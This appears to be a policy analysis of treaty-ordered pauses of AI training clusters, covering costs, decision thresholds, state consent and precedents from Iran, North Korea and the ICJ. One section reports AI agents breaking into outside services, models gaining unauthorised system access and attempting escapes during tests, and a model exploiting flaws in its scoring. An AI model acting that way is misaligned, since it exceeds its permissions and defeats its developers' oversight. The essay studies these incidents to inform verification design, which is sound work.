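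The draft treaty goes further and permits sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort against a state that is developing superintelligence. Those are responses to a violation. The verification body must be able to undo an interim measure if the accused state is innocent.

### Copies on other machines

A pause affects only the machines it covers. If the accused state has already copied a checkpoint to another site, it can continue the run there, at a speed that depends on the chips it can still use.

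In the example, the run has 17 days left when the verification body powers off the 1,000 chips. If the state has another 1,000 chips elsewhere, it finishes the run almost on schedule. If it has only 250, it needs about ten weeks. A pause therefore gains the least time against the United States and China, which have the most chips elsewhere.

A state could even plan a run around pauses. Suppose monitors take twelve days to notice a secret run at any site. The 29-day run in the example could then spend twelve days on one declared cluster, twelve on a second and five on a third, and finish before the third alarm. To prevent this, the verification body would have to increase monitoring at all of the state's clusters after the first alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers turning off all of a state's declared clusters during an investigation, which would cost far more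 and still leave undeclared ones running.

The first step after an alarm should therefore be to restrict the cluster's outside connections. Under the 1-megabit limit, the eight pods of a 1,000-chip cluster would need about twelve days to send out a model of 1,000 gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary research suggesting that developers could compress a model to about one bit per weight, which would cut the time to a day and a half. The limit also doesn't help if the operator routinely backs up every checkpoint to another site.

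### The cost of idle chips

At the 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. The first row of the table spreads this sum over an assumed working life of four years. The other rows use assumed hourly rents, since rental prices change quickly.

| Basis, for 100,000 chips | Per day | 10 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price over four years | $2.1 million | $21 million | $128 million |
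| Rent of $1 per chip-hour | $2.4 million | $24 million | $144 million |
| Rent of $2 per chip-hour | $4.8 million | $48 million | $288 million |
| Rent of $4 per chip-hour | $9.6 million | $96 million | $576 million |

Rent also has to cover the building, the network, the staff and a profit, so it is the better measure of what an owner loses. The owner saves some electricity. A hundred thousand H100s use roughly 100 megawatts, which costs about $170,000 a day at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour.

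For the 1,000-chip cluster in the example, a ten-day pause at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $480,000. The real cost could be much higher if customers leave for a competitor or a hospital loses a service it depends on. It could be lower, because some operators could move their customers to other data centres.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Two AI companies gave some evidence in 2026 of how a partial pause works. OpenAI stopped some of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. It first paused inference with its most advanced models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then examined each type of job separately to decide whether it could resume.

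OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

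Anthropic paused training too, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that for several weeks the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a newer version of the software.

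Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview, which had begun to exploit flaws in how the company scored its work, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it banned changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as having problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

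Both companies stopped selected jobs while other work continued. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, points out that each company stopped only the work it could not yet trust. The February case shows that a large run can resume from a checkpoint.

A treaty pause would be harder, because the two companies chose what to stop and when to resume. They knew which jobs were running, had no reason to hide them, and did not have to prove to a rival that anything had stopped. The cases are better evidence that a developer can survive a selective pause of several weeks than that an inspector could enforce one.

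### When to order a pause

The verification body has to decide before it knows whether the accusation is true. Let p be the probability that a violation is under way, c the cost of pausing an innocent cluster, and L the loss if a prohibited run continues. Pausing wrongly costs (1 − p) × c on average, and failing to pause costs p × L. Pausing is the better choice if

p × L > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (c + L).

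A ten-day shutdown of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour makes c $48 million. If L is $1 billion, the threshold is 4.6 per cent. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, the probability of a secret run was 1 per cent at the first alarm, 3 per cent once investigators had seen busy chips and empty logs, and 25 per cent after a failed re-execution. The verification body would therefore wait for the re-execution before shutting the cluster down. If L is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, and the body would shut down all 100 clusters at the first alarm. The 99 wrongful pauses would cost about $4.8 billion, less than half the loss they were meant to prevent.

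Milder measures have lower thresholds. Preserving logs costs so little that it makes sense after almost any alarm. If the training jobs occupy a tenth of the cluster, stopping only those jobs for ten days costs $4.8 million, so with L at $1 billion the threshold is 0.5 per cent. The verification body could stop those jobs immediately, and would then need to shut down the whole cluster only if it believed that prohibited training was continuing in disguise.

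The formula assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss, but the state may be able to continue the run from a checkpoint elsewhere. If the pause stops the run with probability q, the threshold becomes c ÷ (c + qL). With q at 0.1 and L at $1 billion, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 32 per cent, and even a failed re-execution would not justify the pause. L should also count only the loss that a pause would prevent compared with waiting for the verdict. That amount is small if the inquiry passes the timing test and large if the run would finish before the verdict.

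OpenAI applies a similar principle to its own models. If its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes sense if pausing one activity does much less harm than another break-in would. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left flawed environments in training too long. This suggests that staff should have to meet a high standard before they dismiss an alert.

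Owners can estimate c from rents and contracts, but L depends on what the unfinished model would be able to do, which nobody can reliably predict. It also depends on how a government values the result. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. On that view, if one prohibited run might lead to superintelligence, almost any alarm would justify a pause. A government that sees a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP as an ordinary product would put L near zero and rarely order a pause.

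The payoffs in Gan's model show how much the answer depends on such judgements. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6 instead of 2.5, so L is 1.9. Suppose wrongly pausing one cluster causes a loss of 0.1 in the same units. The threshold is then 5 per cent. If strategic control of the technology were worth 1 instead of the 4 that Gan assumes, L would fall to 0.55 and the threshold would rise to 15 per cent. If it were worth 10, the threshold would be 2 per cent. This calculation extends the model, in which no alarm is ever disputed.

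The risk of catastrophe is just as uncertain. For development at full speed, Gan uses the 75 per cent probability from the AI Futures Project's example as the upper end of a range, and also reports results for 25 per cent.

The same payoffs suggest why a pause would be worth having even if governments disagreed about L. Without that option, a country can respond to an alarm only by restarting its own programme, which gains it 0.4 if the accusation is true and loses it 1.5 if the accusation is false. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the accusation is true (1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.4) = 0.79). A working pause lets it act on much weaker evidence without ending the agreement.

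In a dispute, neither side would have much reason to state its numbers honestly. The accuser gains when its rival's chips sit idle, so it could exaggerate L. The accused state could exaggerate c, particularly for a military cluster whose work it refuses to describe. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing which measure follows each kind of alarm before anyone knows whose cluster it will affect.

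## Whether an accused state would accept a pause

The accused state controls the flagged cluster's building, its power supply and the people who run the chips. A pause therefore depends on its consent until chips exist that a rival can disable remotely and a government cannot tamper with. An innocent government would have serious reasons to refuse.

### The accused state's objections

A pause imposes a penalty before anyone has proved a violation. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, 99 had innocent causes, so a government that stops a cluster at the first alarm will almost always do so needlessly. The operator cannot recover the lost days, and its customers may have moved to a foreign competitor by the time investigators clear it.

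A rival would also have a reason to raise alarms. Suppose a country leads by six months, its top developer depends on one large cluster, and the verification body pauses that cluster four times in a year for ten days each. The developer loses 40 days, more than a fifth of the lead, even though nobody has broken the agreement. The rival could even cause alarms by interfering with a meter or passing on false intelligence. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. They would probably see a pause that followed an American complaint the same way.

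The cluster may also do work that the government cannot interrupt. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government might tolerate ten days without a commercial service, but it would be very unlikely to switch off its intelligence analysis during a border crisis, when a hostile rival would most want that analysis stopped.

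*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley takes two examples from their work. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. He places AI clusters between the two, because their buildings are conspicuous but the same chips can do permitted or prohibited work.

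Inspectors checking for a prohibited run could also learn much else about the accused state. Daley's examples include how quickly it can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading developer organises its training. Even attestations alone, collected over months, could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments and how often its chips fail. A rival can store such data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the accused state has to consider what future systems might extract from it.

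### How transparency can threaten security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) turn this last objection into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it and offers concessions in return for restraint. Letting monitors in makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

The monitored state keeps the agreement if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could gain. Without the model's discount on future payoffs, the condition is

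[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that the secret project succeeds before the next report, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses once others discover the cheating. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 1.5, G is 4 and k is 0.1. Monitors then need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting the project if λ is 0.2, and at least 62 per cent if λ is 0.3. Shorter training runs raise λ, so the accused state has to allow more intrusive monitoring as training methods improve.

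Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. Suppose that limit is a 50 per cent chance of detection. Both sides would then accept monitoring of the slower project if the chance of detection were between 33 and 50 per cent, but no level of monitoring of the faster project would satisfy both.

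Under the formula's assumptions, a finished weapon becomes known at once, which is why λ also appears on the left. But a state could keep a finished AI model secret. Without the λ on the left, deterring the slower project would require a 58 per cent chance of detection, and even certain detection would not deter the faster one.

If monitoring gave the other side no military advantage, the two states could always agree on how much monitoring to allow, however great the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame most failures of arms control on the other information that inspections would reveal. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An accused state could likewise refuse access because it has fewer working chips than its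 rivals believe.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by narrowing the inspection. In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders had by then decided that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them.

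A pause can also replace some of the inspectors' access. A power meter reading of zero shows that the chips are off without revealing what they computed before, so a government with secrets might prefer shutting down its chips to opening its records. The pause would still reveal something if a rival noticed which services failed when the cluster shut down.

### Why refusal is weak evidence of guilt

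Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein's regime. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and inspections of his palaces would have shown how. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites connected to his security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

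Senior American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting its leadership, but this did not change the officials' view. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

The same mistake is possible with a flagged cluster. In the example of 100 alarms, investigators who had seen busy chips and empty logs put the probability of a secret run at 1 in 34. Suppose a guilty state refuses to open its records nine times out of ten. The table shows how much a refusal raises that probability, depending on how often innocent states refuse (the refusal rates are assumptions).

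| Type of cluster | Innocent states that refuse | Probability of a secret run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Purely commercial | 3 in 100 | 48 per cent |
| Mixed | 30 in 100 | 8 per cent |
| Mostly military | 60 in 100 | 4 per cent |

A refusal to pause a run at a commercial cluster is strong evidence of a violation, while a refusal at a military cluster is very weak evidence. The verification body can make refusals more informative by requesting things an innocent state could easily grant. If a state rejects both an inspection and a supervised shutdown, and has no urgent work to protect, fewer innocent explanations remain.

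Consent to a pause is also ambiguous evidence of innocence. A guilty state that has copied its latest checkpoint to another site loses little by switching off the flagged cluster, and it gains a reputation for cooperating.

### Reasons to accept

An accused state has a reason to accept a pause, because the same rule would also stop its rival's cluster. A government that refuses a pause this year will find it hard to demand one next year, when the alarm may concern a training run that it fears. Finke argues that if states cannot switch off one another's chips, their main reason to comply with an AI agreement is that a violation would damage their reputation. A state that refuses a pause suffers some of that damage even if it is innocent.

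The larger risk is that the rival leaves the agreement in response and restarts its own programme. In Gan's model, each country's payoff from cooperating at the start of the halt is about 0.64 higher than from racing, after subtracting the cost of monitoring. If each wrongful pause reduced a country's payoff by 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, the country could accept six before it preferred to race. A year into the halt it could accept only two, because monitoring has become more expensive. A government that values the agreement can therefore tolerate a few short pauses, but frequent ones could destroy the agreement.

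Domestic politics could also affect whether a state accepts a pause. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. At such times, governments that previously expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A government might therefore agree to strict rules on pauses during a brief political opening, and a later government might be unwilling to obey them.

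### Iran's suspension, 2003–2006

On 21 October 2003, fourteen months after the plant at Natanz was revealed, Iran agreed with the three European governments, the E3, to suspend uranium enrichment. In April 2004 it also stopped making centrifuge components. In June its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, announced that Iran would reconsider that part of the suspension because the Europeans had not kept their commitments, according to Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2004).

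Iran accepted a broader suspension in Paris on 15 November 2004. It covered making, importing, installing and running centrifuges, all work on separating plutonium, and all production at uranium conversion plants, according to the text reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives* (2004). The IAEA would verify the suspension, which would last while talks on a permanent agreement continued. The E3 recognised it as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". In return, they would resume talks on a trade agreement and support Iran's bid to join the World Trade Organization. Iran also avoided a referral to the UN Security Council that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*.

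The scope of the suspension remained in dispute after Iran signed the agreement. Iran wanted to keep 20 centrifuges running for research. It dropped the demand once the IAEA Board's resolution also described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*. IRNA (2004) described a compromise under which the agency would watch the 20 machines without sealing them. In the resolution (IAEA, 2004), the Board noted with concern that Iran had kept producing uranium hexafluoride until 22 November, a week after it signed, although the Board had asked it in September to stop immediately. If a pause on AI training took effect after a similar delay, a flagged cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete several runs of 10^24 FLOP in that week.

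IRNA's *Rowhani* (2004) reported that Rouhani told reporters the suspension should last "a few months and not years". In August 2005 Iran restarted its conversion plant. On 3 January 2006 it announced that it would resume centrifuge research, and a week later it removed the seals with inspectors present. DW's *EU* (2006) reported that European officials called this a violation of the agreement. Iran's notice to the IAEA described the suspension as "voluntary and non-legally binding". Calling the suspension voluntary had made it acceptable, but also made it easy to end.

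On 4 February, the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Iran then stopped applying the additional protocol and demanded the removal of all seals and cameras that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. The IAEA removed them on 12 February, a day after Iran had begun feeding gas into a centrifuge. The threat of a referral had helped keep the suspension in place, and once the Board carried it out, Iran had less reason to cooperate.

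In 2005 Rouhani explained to senior officials why accepting the suspension suited Iran. In the extracts published as The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, he told them Iran had suspended only the activities in which it had no technical problems. During the talks Iran completed much of the conversion plant at Esfahan and postponed a referral. An AI developer could use a pause similarly, by preparing data and testing methods on other chips, so the cost of the idle cluster may overstate what the accused state loses.

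### North Korea's freeze, 1994–2002

North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection in February 1993, but on 21 October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and promised to freeze its plutonium programme. Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* lists the frozen sites: a working 5-megawatt reactor, two larger reactors under construction, a fuel factory and a reprocessing plant. IAEA inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon complex throughout the freeze to verify it.

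In return, an international consortium, KEDO, was to build two modern power reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year for the electricity it was giving up, according to a fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS, 1996). That much oil supplies about 210 megawatts year-round if a power plant turns a third of its heat into electricity. North Korea's only working reactor could supply 5 megawatts. The oil therefore mostly replaced electricity from reactors that did not exist yet, and an accused state could similarly claim compensation for what it had planned to do with its chips.

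The freeze held at the listed sites for eight years, but in October 2002 North Korea acknowledged a separate uranium enrichment programme, according to American officials. The consortium responded on 14 November by suspending the oil from December (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). On 12 December North Korea declared the freeze over. In a statement quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, it said it had agreed to the freeze on the premise that it would receive the oil. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, it then cut the seals and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on the 31st, 47 days after the decision to suspend the oil.

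The Framework had also postponed resolving the original dispute. North Korea did not have to answer the IAEA's questions about its past plutonium production until builders had completed a significant part of the reactor project, which never happened. North Korea had little reason to hurry, and the other governments were content to have the plutonium programme stopped. A pause on a cluster could replace a verdict in the same way.

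Both freezes lasted far longer than an investigation of a training run should take, which suggests that states can keep to a pause they have accepted. But governments took 14 and 20 months to negotiate the freezes, and a cluster of 10,000 chips can complete a prohibited run in 28 hours. States would therefore have to consent to a pause when they join the treaty, before any alarm.

### Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

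Some states have agreed in advance to obey temporary orders. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can order provisional measures to protect both sides' rights until it gives judgment. These measures do not decide who is right. To order them, the Court must find that it appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible and linked to the measures, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final decision.

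A verification body could use similar conditions for a pause. A run that is days from completion is urgent, and nobody can reliably recall a model once its owner has copied it. An accusation would need to be plausible, not proven, so busy chips with empty logs might be enough even though most such cases have an innocent explanation.

States long disagreed about whether the Court's provisional measures were binding. Germany went to the Court on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona carried it out that day. On 27 June 2001, the Court ruled that its provisional measures are binding.

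Some governments have disobeyed interim orders from the International Court of Justice. In June 1973 the Court told France to avoid nuclear tests that would cause radioactive fallout in Australia and New Zealand. France, which denied that the Court had jurisdiction, resumed atmospheric testing the following month. On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued the war.

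A government may also lack the domestic legal power to carry out a pause it has accepted. In July 2008, while considering a request from Mexico, the Court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen. The federal government had tried to secure a review of his conviction, but the US Supreme Court had ruled that it could not force Texas to provide one, and Texas executed him in August. Most large AI clusters in the United States belong to private companies, so a US government that promises to pause them needs a domestic law that lets it give the order. Without one, a company could challenge the pause in court until the run had ended.

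The Court has had more success with an order that applied to both sides. In July 2011 it told Cambodia and Thailand to withdraw their troops from a disputed area around the Preah Vihear temple, and both did so a year later.

The ICJ is unlikely to provide the pause an AI treaty needs. It took one day to issue an interim order in LaGrand's case, 18 days in Ukraine's and 44 in Australia's. It can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. An AI treaty could give the court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, but a permanent member could still veto enforcement in the Security Council.

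### A state's yearly burden of false alarms

Whether a government would consent in advance depends partly on how often it would have to stop innocent clusters. The expected yearly cost is

number of false alarms × days paused × cost per day.

Take a state with 20 monitored clusters of 100,000 H100s each. The verification body compares each cluster's meters with its logs once a week, and 1 per cent of these checks raise a false alarm. That makes 20 × 52 × 0.01, or about ten false alarms a year. If each leads to a ten-day shutdown at the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the state loses

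10 × 10 × $4.8 million = $480 million.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares the loss with the $35 billion that all the chips would earn in a year.

| Assumption | Pauses a year | Days each | Cost per day | Yearly cost | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 10 | $4.8 million | $480 million | 1.4% |
| 5 per cent of checks raise a false alarm | 52 | 10 | $4.8 million | $2.5 billion | 7.1% |
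| Inquiries last 60 days | 10 | 60 | $4.8 million | $2.9 billion | 8.2% |
| Only training jobs stop (a tenth of the chips) | 10 | 10 | $0.48 million | $48 million | 0.14% |
| Shutdown only after a failed re-execution | 0.3 | 10 | $4.8 million | $14 million | 0.04% |

The last row uses the earlier example, in which three of the 99 innocent clusters failed re-execution. Waiting for that test would make the burden almost negligible, but a secret run would continue in the meantime.

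An average also does not show the worst case. If one faulty software update triggered alarms at all 20 clusters, the state would lose $960 million in ten days and have no large cluster running. A government would probably fear this more than the ordinary yearly cost. The treaty could bar the verification body from shutting down more than, say, a quarter of a state's chips at once, but a state could then protect a secret run by deliberately triggering alarms at its other clusters.

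### Terms that might win consent

If each kind of alarm automatically triggered an agreed measure, nobody would have to vote or accuse anyone, which would reassure a state that fears politically motivated accusations. But cheats would know which triggers to avoid, and a tip from a spy or a whistleblower might not match any of them. A rival could also trigger a pause by damaging a meter, so the verification body would need a quick way to lift a pause when it found signs of sabotage.

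A fixed expiry date would prevent a repeat of the eight-year freeze. In the opening example, the run had 17 days left when the alarm came. A ten-day pause would give investigators and governments 27 days, but the slowest inquiry without laboratory work takes 51. A guilty state could delay its answers until the pause ran out. The treaty could extend the pause for as long as the accused state withheld records, though an honest state with slow lawyers would then wait longer too.

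The accuser could also have to pause a cluster of the same size. The order to Cambodia and Thailand suggests that governments find it easier to obey a measure that binds both sides. A matching pause would discourage frivolous accusations, but it would also discourage well-founded ones. A guilty state with a copy of its checkpoint elsewhere would gain, because its secret run would continue while its rival's lawful work stopped. The requirement would also fit badly with pauses triggered automatically by a meter's alarm, because there would be no accuser.

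Compensation for false alarms would answer the complaint that a pause punishes a state before anything is proven. A rate per chip-hour, fixed in advance, would stop the accused state from exaggerating its losses. But if the rate equaled full rent, an operator with spare chips would profit from false alarms and have no reason to maintain its equipment. The treaty could pay less than full rent, and nothing if the operator's own fault caused the alarm. The $480 million in the example is of the same order as the IAEA's annual regular budget, so a verification body that had to pay it might hesitate to order pauses. The end of the North Korean freeze shows that a state may stop complying soon after payments stop.

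A yearly limit on challenges would cap the burden. But if there are ten false alarms and one real one, and the rival state can challenge only three, chosen at random, the chance of picking the real one is 27 per cent. Better evidence would raise that chance. Negotiators could also exclude challenges that uncover a violation from the limit, so that a government would be more willing to use one when its evidence was good.

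Exemptions for sensitive work would probably matter most to the military, but a cheating state could hide its secret run under one. How much they weaken assurance depends on their size and the treaty's ceiling. An exempt cluster of 1,000 H100s would need years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could pass a ceiling as low as the one in MIRI's draft within two weeks, so under that ceiling even a small exemption would defeat the rule. The treaty could instead limit the bandwidth between exempt chips, which inspectors can check without seeing the work.

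A neutral monitor that saw everything and reported only whether the state complied might make exemptions less necessary. Coe and Vaynman consider this a way to avoid the conflict between transparency and security, provided that both sides trust the monitor to report a violation and to keep out spies. After what happened to the inspection teams in Iraq, an accused state would want to choose some of the staff itself and check every file that leaves the building, and its rival would then wonder what those staff had left out of the monitor's report.
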